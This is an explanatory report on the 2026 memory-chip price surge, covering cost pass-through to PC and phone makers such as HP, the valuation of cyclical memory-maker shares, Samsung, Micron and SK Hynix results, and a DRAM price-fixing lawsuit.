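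The example assumes that manufacturing costs don't change with the selling price. This is roughly true of a chip factory, because its machines, cleanrooms and staff cost about the same whatever the chips sell for. Even if the cost per chip rose by a quarter, to $5, the maker would still earn $25. The example also leaves out changes in the number of chips sold, but this makes little difference because DRAM shipments barely grew during the price rise.

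The first part of a price rise has the largest proportional effect on profit. When the chip sells for $6, a 10% increase adds 60 cents to a profit of $2, or 30%. When it sells for $30, a 10% increase adds $3 to a profit of $26, or about 12%. Price falls also have a larger proportional effect when the chip sells for less. A maker selling at $30 can absorb a 10% price cut fairly easily, but a return to $6 would reduce its profit per chip by 92%, and a further fall of a third would leave it with no profit.

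### A PC maker's costs

Memory and storage made up 15 to 18% of HP's bill of materials at the beginning of its 2026 financial year and close to 40% by the last quarter, which ended in October (Alspach, 2026, *HP's AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates*).

At 16.5%, the middle of HP's starting range, memory and storage account for $99 of a PC's $600 parts bill, and the other parts cost $501. If the other parts still cost $501 but fall to 60% of the bill, the total is $501 divided by 0.6, or $835. Memory and storage then cost $334, which is 3.4 times as much as before, although their share of the bill is only 2.4 times as large, because the total has also grown.

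If the maker had been selling this PC to retailers for $800, it was earning $200 on each before other running costs. The table shows what it earns at four possible new prices.

| What the maker does | New price | Price increase | Pass-through | Profit per PC | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the price alone | $800 | none | 0% | −$35 | −4% |
| Recovers half the extra cost | $917.50 | 15% | 50% | $82.50 | 9% |
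| Keeps its profit in dollars | $1,035 | 29% | 100% | $200 | 19% |
| Keeps its percentage margin | $1,113 | 39% | 133% | $278 | 25% |

The last two rows are easy to confuse when reading company results. A maker that recovers every dollar of the extra cost still reports a drop in gross margin from 25% to 19%, because it earns the same $200 on a more expensive machine. A lower percentage margin doesn't prove that the company earns less on each PC. To keep its margin at 25%, it has to raise its price by about $1.33 for each extra dollar of cost. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review written for the UK's competition regulator, notes that some studies measure pass-through in money and others in percentages, which often makes their results hard to compare.

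Higher prices also reduce the maker's sales. If it charges $1,035 and sells 20% fewer PCs, its total gross profit falls by 20%. To make up for that, it would need to charge $1,085 to earn $250 on each PC, which would probably reduce sales further.

The example simplifies HP's position in at least two ways. HP's figures are averages across all its PCs, and during the year it sold a growing proportion of AI PCs, which often contain more memory, so some of the increase in memory's share may come from the extra memory and not from higher prices. HP also expects processors to become more expensive, though by less than memory. If parts other than memory cost more, the total bill will be higher than $835.

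### How much of the cost customers pay

Economists first worked out the theory of pass-through for taxes. It also applies to costs, because a tax of $10 per unit affects a seller's price in the same way as $10 of extra cost. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, set out the standard results and extended them to markets with only a few sellers.

In a perfectly competitive market, no seller is large enough to influence the price. Pass-through then depends on two elasticities, which measure the percentage change in the quantity that buyers want, or sellers offer, when the price changes by 1%:

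pass-through = 1 ÷ (1 + elasticity of demand ÷ elasticity of supply)

If supply and demand are equally elastic, buyers pay half of the extra cost. If sellers can produce any quantity at the same cost per unit, supply is perfectly elastic and buyers pay all of it. When such a market is competitive, sellers have no spare profit to absorb the cost, so some leave until the price rises enough to cover it. If buyers would stop buying at the slightest price increase, sellers bear the whole cost.

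A monopolist passes on half of a cost increase if its cost per unit doesn't depend on how many it makes and demand is linear, meaning that each extra dollar on the price loses the same number of sales. In the PC example, suppose only one company sells PCs, demand is linear, and nobody will pay more than $1,000. The most profitable price is then halfway between the unit cost and $1,000. When the cost of parts rises by $235, from $600 to $835, that price rises by half as much, from $800 to $917.50. If the company passed on the full increase, it would charge $1,035 and sell nothing.

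Even at its best price, $917.50, the monopolist sells 59% fewer PCs, earns $82.50 on each instead of $200, and loses 83% of its total gross profit. A real PC maker should expect much smaller losses, because some real buyers would pay more than $1,000.

Most device markets lie between these two cases. In a simple model where identical companies sell the same product, demand is linear and unit costs are constant, two companies pass on two-thirds of a shared cost increase and four pass on 80%. The proportion passed on approaches 100% as the number of companies grows.

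#### Why a shared cost is easier to pass on

When a company raises its price, some customers may stop buying the product and others may switch to a competitor. If every competitor faces the same cost increase, they all have reason to raise prices, which leaves customers with fewer cheap alternatives. But competitors can take customers from a company that is alone in facing higher costs by keeping their own prices the same.

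In the simple model, according to RBB Economics, a cost increase that affects only one company raises the market price by as much as a shared increase would, divided by the number of companies. With four PC makers, a shared increase of $235 would raise the market price by $188, but the same increase for only one of them would raise it by $47. The gap is usually smaller when products differ, because some customers will pay extra for the brand they prefer.

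Evidence from oil refining supports the distinction. *Pass-Through of Own and Rival Cost Shocks*, by Muehlegger and Sweeney, studied American refineries during the fracking boom, which changed the cost of crude oil for some refineries and not others. The share of a cost change that refineries passed on in their prices ranged from almost nothing to the full amount, depending on whether the change affected one company, a region or the whole industry.

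The monopoly result has weaker support as a rule of thumb. *Cost-Price Relationships in a Concentrated Economy*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that companies in industries dominated by a few large firms passed on more of their costs, the opposite of what the simple model predicts. An increase in concentration like that of 2005 to 2019 made pass-through 27% larger. This may be because demand isn't linear. If the customers who remain after a price increase are the ones who care least about price, even a monopolist can pass on more than half of the extra cost, and sometimes more than all of it.

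A rise in memory prices increases costs for all device makers, but not equally. Suppose a large PC maker's supply agreements limit its cost increase to $150 per PC, while a small competitor pays the full $235. If competition keeps the rise in PC prices to about $150, the large maker earns about the same profit per PC as before, and the small one earns about $85 less. The small maker can pass on only the part of the increase that both companies face.

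HP's finance chief, Karen Parkhill, said in November 2026 that higher prices and a shift toward more expensive models "did not fully cover the rapidly rising costs", according to NDTV Profit's *HP Gives Profit Forecast Aiming Tighter Grip On Memory Costs*.

### Which device makers are most exposed

IG analyst Fabien Yip saw a high risk for makers of smartphones and game consoles and a medium risk for PC makers and hyperscalers, according to The Straits Times. She considered memory's share of a company's costs and the company's leverage over supply and prices.

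When memory prices rise, memory's share of a product's parts cost determines how much the parts bill rises. If the price of memory triples and nothing else changes, the bill rises by twice memory's original share. That is a 10% increase for a product with 5% of its parts cost in memory, 33% for one with 16.5%, and 60% for one with 30%. A company that makes expensive machines with little memory in them can therefore ignore a price rise that would be a crisis for a maker of cheap phones.

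Bargaining power then determines who pays for the increase. A company needs it with suppliers to get chips at all and to get them on reasonable terms. It also needs it with customers to raise prices without losing too many of them. Some companies have only one kind. A large phone maker, for example, may secure all the memory it needs but find that its customers won't accept a higher price.

The high risk rating for phones fits earlier memory booms. Mark Newman, who covers memory companies at the research firm Bernstein, says phone makers were sensitive to price, which limited how far memory prices could rise. Data center owners can pay more because they don't have to sell their equipment to consumers, according to Axios' *Why the market's biggest winners look so cheap* (2026). That may be why Yip rated hyperscalers only medium risk, even though they buy enormous amounts of memory.

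Yip's ranking covers whole industries and gives no figures, so it is only a rough guide to any one company. ABI Research's *AI's Brutal Trade-off* focuses on company size. It predicted that scale, stockpiles and established supply deals would protect Lenovo, Xiaomi, Huawei, Apple and HP from the worst short-term disruption, and warned that MSI, Gigabyte and Acer might have to raise prices and could struggle to survive. Yip's warning about phones was the better guide for Xiaomi, whose profit more than halved, although competition in the car market also hurt the company.

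### What delays the effect

A rise in chip prices takes time to reach a device maker's accounts. In February 2026, fund managers were already studying which companies could postpone or reduce the damage. The Business Times listed three responses that month: securing supplies in advance, raising prices and redesigning products to use less memory.

#### Old inventory

A PC maker that bought three months' supply of memory before the increase can keep building PCs with $99 of memory in each while new buyers pay $334. If it raises its prices right away, it will earn more than usual for a while. When the cheap stock runs out, its costs jump, even if the market price of memory hasn't changed that month.

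Taiwan's module makers buy chips and assemble them into memory sticks and SSDs. 隋 explains in *被問明年記憶體還漲？* (Business Today, Taiwan) that these companies profit from the difference between what they paid for their inventory and the current price, so they need prices to keep climbing quickly. Transcend's gross margin fell from 77% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56.5% in the third, and its chairman said the cheap inventory it had built up over about a year was gone. Adata's margin fell from about 55% in the first quarter to 36% in the third. Inventory was not the only influence, since Team Group, another module maker, raised its margin from 43% to 49% over the same quarter by selling more to AI server and industrial customers.

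Old inventory has the opposite effect when prices fall. A company that stocked up when prices were highest has to keep using expensive chips after its competitors have begun buying cheaper ones.

#### Long-term supply agreements

In February 2026 HP told investors that long-term agreements covered its memory needs for the financial year ending in October, and that it had built up inventory for its most important products (*Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026).

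An agreement on quantity doesn't necessarily fix the price. HP's memory and storage costs more than doubled as a share of its parts bill during the year the agreements covered, so the agreements evidently left HP exposed to much of the increase. They may still have softened it, because the cost of memory and storage in the PC example rises 3.4 times, while DRAM contract prices had risen to almost five times their September 2025 level by mid-May. The comparison is rough, because HP also buys NAND and its financial year began after prices had started to rise.

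Long-term agreements also slow the effect on sellers. Price ceilings reduce a memory maker's gains when the market price rises, while guaranteed quantities or minimum prices reduce its losses when the market price falls. SanDisk's contracts cover about half of its output for its next financial year.

#### Redesign

If the PC maker in the example installs a quarter less memory and storage in each machine, its parts bill falls by about $84, from $835 to about $752. If it doesn't also lower its price, it has in effect raised it, because the customer pays the same for a less capable PC.

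Redesign takes time because a company has to test new parts before using them. HP said in February that it had halved the time it needed to approve new material. By November, consumer electronics makers were reducing the storage in their products, and TrendForce cited this as one reason for lowering its NAND price forecast, according to 隋.

Customers can also delay the damage by buying early. HP sold 14% more consumer PCs in the quarter it reported in February than a year earlier, and attributed some of the unusually strong sales to people trying to avoid price increases. Early buying improves a device maker's results at the start of a shortage but hurts them later, since most of those customers won't need another PC for years.

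### How long the profits last and what the shares are worth

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits, and one year's profit is usually a small fraction of the total. To add up profits from different years, investors discount the later ones. At a discount rate of 10%, $110 due in a year is worth $100 today, and so is $121 due in two years.

Suppose a memory maker normally earns 10 a year, earns 100 a year during a shortage, and then goes back to 10. It pays out its profit at the end of each year and doesn't grow. In normal times the company is worth 100, which is 10 divided by a discount rate of 10%. A shortage adds 90 for each year it lasts, discounted to today. The table gives the result for several lengths of shortage. The last column shows a device maker that also normally earns 10 but earns only 2 a year during the shortage.

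| Expected length of shortage | Value of memory maker | Value divided by current profit | Value of device maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 182 | 1.8 | 93 |
| 2 years | 256 | 2.6 | 86 |
| 5 years | 441 | 4.4 | 70 |
| 10 years | 653 | 6.5 | 51 |
| Permanent | 1,000 | 10 | 20 |

If investors start to expect a two-year shortage instead of a five-year one, the memory maker's value falls 42%, from 441 to 256. Its current profit is still 100, and it may be reporting the best results in its history. Micron's shares were also 42% below their high in early December, but the match is a coincidence, and the example can't show how long investors expected Micron's profits to last.

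The same change of mind would raise the device maker's value from 70 to 86, or 24%. From the normal value of 100, the device maker can lose at most 80 in the table, while the memory maker can gain up to 900. This helps explain why the gap Bloomberg measured in May came entirely from gains in memory shares.

A share price can also fall just because time passes, even when the forecast behind it was correct. If everyone correctly expects the shortage to last five years, only four remain after the first, and the company is worth 385 instead of 441. Shareholders haven't lost out, because they received 100 during that year.

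#### Why cyclical shares look cheap near a peak

Investors often judge a share by its price-to-earnings ratio, the share price divided by a year's profit per share. The memory maker in the example has a ratio of 10 in normal times and 4.4 during a five-year shortage. It therefore looks less than half as expensive during the shortage, although its value has more than quadrupled. The ratio falls because profit has risen tenfold and investors don't expect that to last.

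The reverse happens in a slump. If the company earns only 2 this year and investors expect it to earn 10 again from next year, it is worth about 93, or 46 times its current profit. Cyclical companies' price-to-profit ratios therefore tend to be lowest at the top of the cycle and highest at the bottom, as GuruFocus' *Valuation* notes. To avoid being misled, investors can compare the share price with average profits over a whole cycle, which *The Little Book of Valuation* describes as a common method. A company that earns 100 in two years out of ten and 10 in the other eight averages 28 a year. At ten times that average, it would be worth 280, only 2.8 times its profit in a boom year.

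Memory makers' price-to-earnings ratios were low throughout the second half of 2026. In July SK Hynix traded at seven times its earnings. In early December Micron traded at 4.2 times the profit expected for the year and SanDisk at 3.4 times. Newman argued in July that investors were wrong to price in an imminent collapse in profits. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought investors had not understood how much AI had changed the memory business.

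A low ratio is weaker evidence of pessimism than Newman's argument suggests. In the example, a company worth 4.2 times its current profit might have a boom that lasts between four and five years before profits return to 10. It might equally have a boom that ends in two years, after which its normal profit is 30 rather than 10. The ratio is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether investors fear a short boom or doubt the profits that will follow it.

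If AI has started a supercycle, as some claim, high profits could last indefinitely. McKinsey's *How to value cyclical companies* (2025) recommends valuing a company under two scenarios, one in which the usual cycle continues and one in which profits stay on a new trend, and weighting each by its probability. Suppose a company would be worth 256 in a two-year shortage and 1,000 in a permanent one, and investors think the two are equally likely. The company is then worth 628. If investors lower the chance of a permanent shortage to one in four, its value falls 30% to 442.

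McKinsey examined 36 cyclical American companies between 1985 and 1997 and found that analysts' profit forecasts almost never included the next downturn. In a group of 15 companies with four-year cycles, share prices behaved roughly as if investors gave equal weight to a normal downturn and to profits continuing on their current path. The data are old and cover industries such as metals, but they suggest that investors don't simply believe the forecasts.

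Micron, a memory maker, showed a similar gap between profit forecasts and share price. In August 2026, analysts had raised their forecasts of its profit for the next 12 months by 27% in three months, but its shares were 29% below their record, according to a commentary on Webull. These forecasts don't cover the third or fourth year of a boom, and in the five-year example the extra profits from the third year onward make up 42% of the company's value.

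News about those later years can therefore move the shares on its own. In mid-November the research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI chips by about 28% for 2028 and about 40% for 2030. Micron's shares were down more than 5% on the morning of 16 November, according to International Business Times' *Micron Stock Sinks Below $740 as AI Chip Selloff, DRAM Price-Fixing Lawsuit*. The crisis at Nvidia and a court ruling that allowed a price-fixing lawsuit against Micron to proceed also contributed to the fall.

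## What the memory makers' accounts show

In its latest reported quarter, which ended on 3 September 2026, Micron took in 4.8 times as much revenue as a year earlier, but the chips it sold cost only about 14% more to make, so almost all of the extra revenue was profit. Samsung's chip division had a similar year, while its phone division, which needs memory for every handset, went from a profit to a loss.

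### The results behind the May records

Samsung published its results for January to March about two weeks before Bloomberg's report of 13 May. Samsung (2026) reported that its chip division made an operating profit of 53.7 trillion won on revenue of 81.7 trillion won, a margin of 66%. This was about 48 times the division's profit a year earlier. Chips brought in 94% of the company's operating profit, according to Financial News (2026).

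The multiple is so large partly because the division earned only about 1.1 trillion won in early 2025. The change from the previous quarter is easier to interpret. The division's sales grew 86%, which Samsung attributed to higher selling prices and its own technology. The division also designs phone processors and makes chips for other companies, and its earnings from contract manufacturing fell during the quarter, so memory alone probably had a margin above 66%.

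Micron's financial year ends around the beginning of September, so its quarters don't match Samsung's. In the first half of its 2026 financial year, which ran to the end of February, Micron had revenue of about $37.5 billion, slightly more than the $37.38 billion it reported for the whole previous year (Micron, *Record fiscal Q4 and full-year revenue driven by AI data center growth*, 2025). The half-year figure is the 2026 total minus the two later quarters.

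### Results since May

Profits kept growing after the share prices peaked. Samsung's operating profit rose to 89.5 trillion won in the second quarter and 107.4 trillion in the third, when it became the first technology company to earn more than 100 trillion won in a quarter. The table compares Samsung's chip division with Micron.

| | Samsung chip division, July–September | Micron, quarter ending around 1 September |
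|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | 33.1 trillion won | $11.3 billion |
| Revenue, 2026 | 147.1 trillion won | $54.2 billion |
| Operating profit, 2025 | 7.0 trillion won | about $3.7 billion |
| Operating profit, 2026 | 106.5 trillion won | $43.8 billion |
| Operating margin, 2025 | 21% | 32% |
| Operating margin, 2026 | 72% | 81% |

Samsung's figures come from Zawya's *Samsung Electronics announces third quarter 2025 results* (2025) and Mathur's *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns* (2026). Micron's latest figures come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Micron posts record earnings, signals upside for Samsung, SK hynix* (2026). Samsung's latest chip profit is worth about $80 billion. It was slightly less than the 107.3 trillion won analysts had expected, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns*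 (2026).

SK Hynix also reported record second-quarter earnings, a day before Samsung, according to Kim (2026). Its net profit (profit after interest and tax) set another record in the third quarter, at 39.77 trillion won, or about $30 billion, according to ABC Color's *Samsung reporta ganancias récord de 56.281 millones de dólares en tercer trimestre* (2026). Samsung's net profit was 75.1 trillion won, nearly twice as much.

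Kioxia and SanDisk sell no DRAM, but flash was lucrative too. Micron's average NAND price was about 80% higher in March to May than in the previous quarter, according to *Micron postQ* (Ansari and Garg, 2026). Micron's non-DRAM revenue, nearly all of it from flash, was about $10 billion in those three months. Based on TrendForce's market share figures for the third quarter, Kioxia's quarterly revenue was probably more than $10 billion and SanDisk's more than $7 billion, though these are rough estimates.

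Micron's results by type of customer show how far the boom had spread beyond specialized AI memory. Revenue at its cloud memory unit rose from $4.5 billion to $16.3 billion in a year. Revenue at a second data center unit grew more than elevenfold, from $1.6 billion to $18 billion, overtaking the cloud unit. Phone and PC companies, which were not building AI data centers, paid Micron $13.1 billion, about 3.5 times as much as a year earlier, according to Mynavi News' *Micronの超絶決算が継続中* (2026).

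That last unit had an operating margin of 88% and was the only one that shipped fewer bits, as Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports. Its operating profit was therefore about $11.5 billion, roughly a quarter of Micron's total. Its results are the clearest link in the accounts between the two sides of the split, because device makers were paying far more for less memory and Micron kept most of the money as operating profit.

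### How much of the growth came from price

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, and memory makers usually tell investors how much each has changed, measuring quantity in bits. In the quarter from March to May 2026, Micron's DRAM revenue rose 67% from the previous quarter to $31.3 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Ansari and Garg report that its average selling price for DRAM rose slightly more than 60%. If the price rose 62%, shipments grew only about 3% (1.67 / 1.62 ≈ 1.03).

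DRAM revenue grew by $12.6 billion, from $18.7 billion. At the old prices, 3% more bits would have added about $0.6 billion. The other $12 billion, or 95% of the increase, depended on higher prices.

A company's average selling price can also rise because it sells a larger proportion of expensive products, even if no individual price does. Micron was expanding its HBM sales at the time, which may explain some of the 60% increase. It can't explain much of it, since contract prices for ordinary DRAM were rising at least as fast that spring.

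Production costs provide a second check, over a full year. Micron's gross margin rose from 44.7% in the summer quarter of 2025 to 86.8% in the same quarter of 2026. Based on its revenue and margins, the chips it sold cost about $6.3 billion to produce in the 2025 quarter and $7.2 billion in the 2026 quarter. Revenue grew by $42.9 billion while production costs grew by $0.9 billion, so Micron kept 98 cents of each additional dollar as gross profit. If Micron had quadrupled its shipments, it would have had to spend far more on materials and factories.

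Volume contributed somewhat more to Samsung's memory revenue growth by the third quarter. The company expected its DRAM shipments to grow by a mid-single-digit percentage from the second quarter and its NAND shipments by a high-single-digit percentage, according to S&P Global. TrendForce forecast that prices would rise 13–18% for DRAM and 10–15% for NAND. If both forecasts were right, volume accounted for about a quarter of the revenue growth in DRAM and over a third in NAND.

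Together they would have raised revenue by about 20%, but the chip division's revenue rose by only 15%. Exchange rates probably explain part of the shortfall. Samsung sells its chips in dollars and reports in won, and the dollar fell from between 1,400 and 1,500 won in the first half of the year to the 1,300s by early October, according to Segye Ilbo's *삼성전자 3분기 영업이익 107조…테크기업 최초 분기 100조 돌파* (2026).

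Micron forecasts a similar pattern for its next quarter, from September to early December. It expects revenue of about $61.5 billion and a gross margin just under 86%. Revenue would rise 13%, but production costs would rise about 20%. About 80 cents of each additional dollar of revenue would still be gross profit, compared with 98 cents over the previous year.

#### Why profits from price are fragile

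Micron earned more by selling roughly the same output at higher prices, so it would lose the gain if prices fell back, even if it kept every customer. When a company earns more by shipping more, it has usually added factories and customers, and competitors need time to take that business away.

Micron's total operating costs were about $10.5 billion in the latest quarter. If its prices halved while its shipments and costs stayed the same, revenue would fall to $27.1 billion and operating profit would fall 62% to $16.6 billion, still over four times its level in the summer of 2025. An 81% fall in prices would eliminate the profit. Prices would then be only a little below those of a year earlier, assuming that Micron's shipments have grown as slowly as its production costs suggest.

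Memory makers were losing money as recently as 2023. In the second quarter of that year, when memory was plentiful, Samsung's chip division lost more than 4 trillion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Q2 Operating Profit 668.5 Billion KRW...Improved from Q1*. Samsung as a whole still made an operating profit of 0.67 trillion won because its other businesses, including phones, more than covered the loss.

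### Samsung's chip and phone divisions

By 2026 the positions had reversed, and profits from chips were making up for weak results in phones. Samsung combines the operating profit of its phone business with that of a much smaller mobile network equipment business. The table compares the combined figure with the chip division's operating profit, in trillions of won.

| Quarter | Chips, 2025 | Chips, 2026 | Phones and networks, 2025 | Phones and networks, 2026 |
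|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | about 1.1 | 53.7 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| April–June | less than 0.7 | 89.2 | 3.1 | −0.7 |
| July–September | 7.0 | 106.5 | 3.6 | −0.6 |

The 2025 phone figures come, in order, from Asia Business Daily's *Chipflation Impact* (2026), Gülen's *Mixed Q2 for Samsung across mobile chips and displays* (2025), and PhoneArena (2025). The upper limit of 0.7 trillion is based on PhoneArena's report that chip profit grew more than tenfold between the second and third quarters of 2025.

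Samsung's phone and network business earned at least four times as much as its chip business in the first half of 2025. Over the first three quarters of 2026, phones and networks earned 1.5 trillion won, down from 11 trillion in the same months of 2025. Chip profit rose by more than 240 trillion won, about 25 times the fall in phone and network profit. Samsung's shareholders owned both businesses and came out far ahead, but shareholders of a company that only makes phones had no chip profit to offset the fall.

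Samsung's phone business lost money even though its sales grew. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue from phones and networks was 33.2 trillion won, up from 29.2 trillion a year earlier, and Samsung (2026) said that the Galaxy S26 and the cheaper A series were selling well. It attributed the lower earnings to component costs across the industry. Operating costs rose by 7.8 trillion won, about twice as much as revenue. Some of that increase came from selling more phones, and components include more than memory, so the figures don't show how much of its extra memory cost Samsung passed on to customers.

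Although Samsung is the world's largest memory maker, its other businesses that use memory had trouble too. Harman, its car electronics and audio subsidiary, earned less in the first quarter, partly because memory constraints raised its expenses. The television and appliance businesses together made a small loss in the second quarter.

In the spring, analysts expected the whole device division, which covers phones, televisions and appliances, to make its first annual loss, according to Financial News. The division made a profit of 3 trillion won in the first quarter, then lost about 0.8 trillion in each of the next two. To end the year with a loss, it would have to lose roughly another 1.4 trillion in the fourth quarter of 2026, much more than in either of the previous two.

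#### What internal prices hide

When Samsung's phone business buys chips from Samsung's chip business, the price affects both divisions' profits but not the company's. Sales between divisions came to about 16 trillion won in the third quarter. The four main divisions had revenues of 147.1, 52.1, 8.0 and 4.3 trillion won, according to The Tribune's *Samsung Electronics posts record USD 80.19 billion operating profit* (2026). These add up to 211.5 trillion, but the company reported 195.3 trillion because it excludes sales between divisions to avoid counting them twice.

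Those internal sales include display panels and processors as well as memory. Samsung's quarterly releases don't break them down or give the price the phone business pays for memory chips. If the chip division had charged the phone business 0.6 trillion won less in the third quarter, the phone business would have broken even and chip profit would have been 105.9 trillion won instead of 106.5 trillion.

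It isn't clear what Samsung's phone division should pay for the company's own memory chips. A chip in a Galaxy phone costs Samsung only what it spent on making it, but Samsung also gives up the profit it could have made by selling that chip to a data center. If the phone division pays the market price, that lost profit counts as a cost in its accounts, and a loss means that Samsung might have earned more by selling the chips. If it pays only the production cost, the same phones look very profitable. The comparison is therefore good evidence of which way memory prices pushed each business, but not of exactly how much the phone business lost.

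### The price-fixing lawsuit

Some buyers think the three big DRAM makers created the shortage on purpose. On 25 June 2026, 14 consumers and three small companies that assemble or distribute PCs filed a proposed class action against Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in a federal court in California. They allege that the three companies have conspired since October 2022 to restrict the supply of conventional DRAM, according to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026). The three earned more than 91% of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025.

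The plaintiffs point to four things the companies did at around the same time. They cut production between October 2022 and April 2023, moved capacity to HBM, announced within three months of one another that they would wind down DDR4, and then failed to expand capacity as prices soared. Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit* lists these along with supporting allegations, including that all three refused long-term DRAM contracts and introduced strict checks on customers.

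The plaintiffs argue that in a competitive market, high prices would have led at least one of the three memory makers to produce more ordinary DRAM and take customers from the others, forcing them to follow. According to VGC's *Judge throws out RAM makers' attempt to dismiss lawsuit*, they also say no other company stepped in because a DRAM factory costs tens of billions of dollars, the manufacturing methods are trade secrets built up over decades, and US export controls keep the newest equipment from Chinese makers.

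Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron reply that each acted in its own interest, and that in a market with so few sellers, all of them face the same pressures and respond in similar ways. They also argue that the case repeats one from 2018 about the price rise of 2016 to 2018. A judge dismissed that case in 2020 because coordination was no more plausible than similar companies following similar strategies, and an appeals court agreed in 2022, according to PYMNTS. The appeals court thought "lawful, unchoreographed free-market behavior" was the more likely explanation, Tom's Hardware reported at the time.

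On 14 November 2026 Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the new case. The companies had quoted an earlier judge's remark that competitors in concentrated markets watch each other like hawks. Wise answered that the allegations were closer to "hawks flying in formation", meaning that the companies were accused of coordinating.

Infobae's *Una jueza dejó avanzar la demanda contra Samsung, SK Hynix y Micron* (2026) explains why the judge distinguished this case from the earlier one. According to the complaint, SK Hynix and Micron started the riskiest production cuts themselves instead of following one market leader. The cuts would have been hard to reverse if the others hadn't joined in. None of the three companies had taken advantage of a nearly 700% price rise by the time the plaintiffs sued.

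The companies' history also counted against them, because DRAM makers had fixed prices between 1998 and 2002. Samsung later paid a criminal fine of $300 million, and Hynix (now SK Hynix) paid $185 million. Micron admitted taking part but escaped prosecution because it was the first to cooperate, according to Tom's Hardware.

Wise has not decided whether the companies colluded. At this stage the plaintiffs only had to allege facts that fit coordination better than separate decisions. Proving collusion will be harder, since parallel price increases are rarely enough by themselves, according to legal experts cited in TrendForce's *New DRAM Price-Fixing Case Against Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron* (2026).

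Samsung's accounts give some support to the defense on the first of the four allegations. A division losing more than 4 trillion won a quarter in 2023 had reason enough to cut production without any agreement. The slump also makes the 700% figure less striking, because the plaintiffs measure the rise over about four years, and memory was unusually cheap for part of that time.

The investment figures are more ambiguous. Samsung's spending on its chip division is due to rise 62% in 2026, to 76.8 trillion won, which does not look like an agreement to keep supply short. But in the second quarter the company's total capital spending was 14.1 trillion won, nearly a third less than analysts had expected, according to S&P Global. In the third quarter Samsung's chip investment was about a quarter of the division's operating profit, and Micron's latest quarterly investment was about a quarter of its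 operating cash flow. The plaintiffs could call that restraint, though the makers could answer that they cannot spend money on machines before they have cleanrooms to put them in.

High margins don't prove coordination either, because scarcity also produces them. When demand exceeds supply, the price rises until enough buyers drop out, whether supply is short because factories take years to build or because three companies agreed not to build them. Micron would report a gross margin of 87% in both cases. Each company may also have held back on its own because it expected the others to do the same, and the 2022 ruling treated that kind of behavior as lawful. To distinguish it from a conspiracy, the court would need evidence that company accounts don't contain, such as messages between competitors or internal records of why each company cut production.

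The three companies have until 7 December to file their formal answers, and Wise has scheduled the first case management conference for 12 January 2027.

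## What the accounts of HP and other PC and phone makers show

In the quarter that ended on 31 October 2026, revenue at HP's PC division rose 14% from a year earlier, but operating profit fell about 41% and PC shipments fell 29%. Memory and storage made up about 40% of the division's parts bill by then, more than twice their share at the start of the financial year.

The company's adjusted earnings per share, which leave out items such as restructuring costs, rose from $3.12 to $3.33 over the year, but would have fallen slightly without refunds of US import tariffs.

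### What HP had reported by 13 May

HP first estimated the effect of higher memory prices in November 2025, just after its 2026 financial year began. In its *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), HP forecast that they would reduce the year's earnings by about 30 cents a share, even after its planned countermeasures. That was roughly a tenth of the $2.90 to $3.20 a share it expected to earn. HP expected most of the effect to come after April.

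When Bloomberg's story appeared on 13 May, HP's latest available results covered November to January. PC revenue had grown 11% and shipments 12%. The PC division's operating margin was 5.0%, down from 5.8% in the previous quarter and slightly below what HP had expected. HP attributed the shortfall to unusually strong sales to consumers and schools, and said its memory costs had risen roughly as planned.

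The bad news in those results was the outlook. On the February call, HP said memory prices had about doubled from the previous quarter and would rise further. It now expected memory and storage to make up about 35% of its parts costs for the year. PC margins would stay below their normal range of 5 to 7% until at least October, and earnings per share would probably be near the bottom of the forecast range.

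As of 13 May, HP's most recently reported earnings per share were still 9% higher than a year earlier. Investors who had sold the shares because of the memory shortage were acting on a forecast that it would reduce earnings.

Two weeks later, HP reported results that seemed to contradict that forecast. From February to April, the PC division's operating profit rose 30% from a year earlier and its margin edged up to 5.2%. HP as a whole earned 86 cents a share, 10 cents above the top of its own forecast. According to HP's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the reasons were cheaper components, redesigned products, higher selling prices and memory bought before the steepest price increases.

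Some of that strength was temporary. HP estimated that business customers buying early to avoid price rises had added 2 to 3% to revenue, and the cheap memory was running out. The 30% increase in profit was also from a low base, because the division's margin had been only about 4.5% a year earlier. Karen Parkhill, the finance chief, warned that PC margins would be lowest in the August to October quarter.

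### The second half of HP's year

Parkhill's warning was accurate. The table shows HP's results from the last quarter of its 2025 financial year to the end of its 2026 financial year. Changes in revenue and shipments are compared with a year earlier.

| Quarter | PC revenue | PCs shipped | PC operating margin | Printing operating margin | Adjusted earnings per share | Part from tariff refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
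| August–October 2025 | +8% | +7% | 5.8% | 18.9% | $0.93 | none |
| November–January | +11% | +12% | 5.0% | 18.3% | $0.81 | none |
| February–April | +13% | lower | 5.2% | 18.3% | $0.86 | none |
| May–July | +18% | −16% | 4.6% | 18.1% | $0.83 | $0.11 |
| August–October 2026 | +14% | −29% | 3.0% | 19.7% | $0.83 | $0.15 |

The figures for May to July come from HP's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), in which a Goldman Sachs analyst gave the 16% drop in shipments. Most of the final-quarter figures come from HP's press release, which TechPowerUp published as *HP Inc. Reports Fiscal 2026 Full Year and Fourth Quarter Results*. The last printing margin comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *HP (HPQ) Q4 2026* (2026).

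In the final quarter, HP's PC division sold 29% fewer machines than a year earlier but took in 14% more revenue, so revenue per PC rose about 61%. Suppose the division had taken in $100 per PC a year earlier. At its 5.8% margin then, it would have spent $94.20 and earned $5.80. In the final quarter it would have taken in about $160.60 per PC and, at a 3.0% margin, earned $4.80. Revenue per PC would have risen by $60.60 and costs by about $61.50, so HP recovered around 98 cents of each extra dollar of cost.

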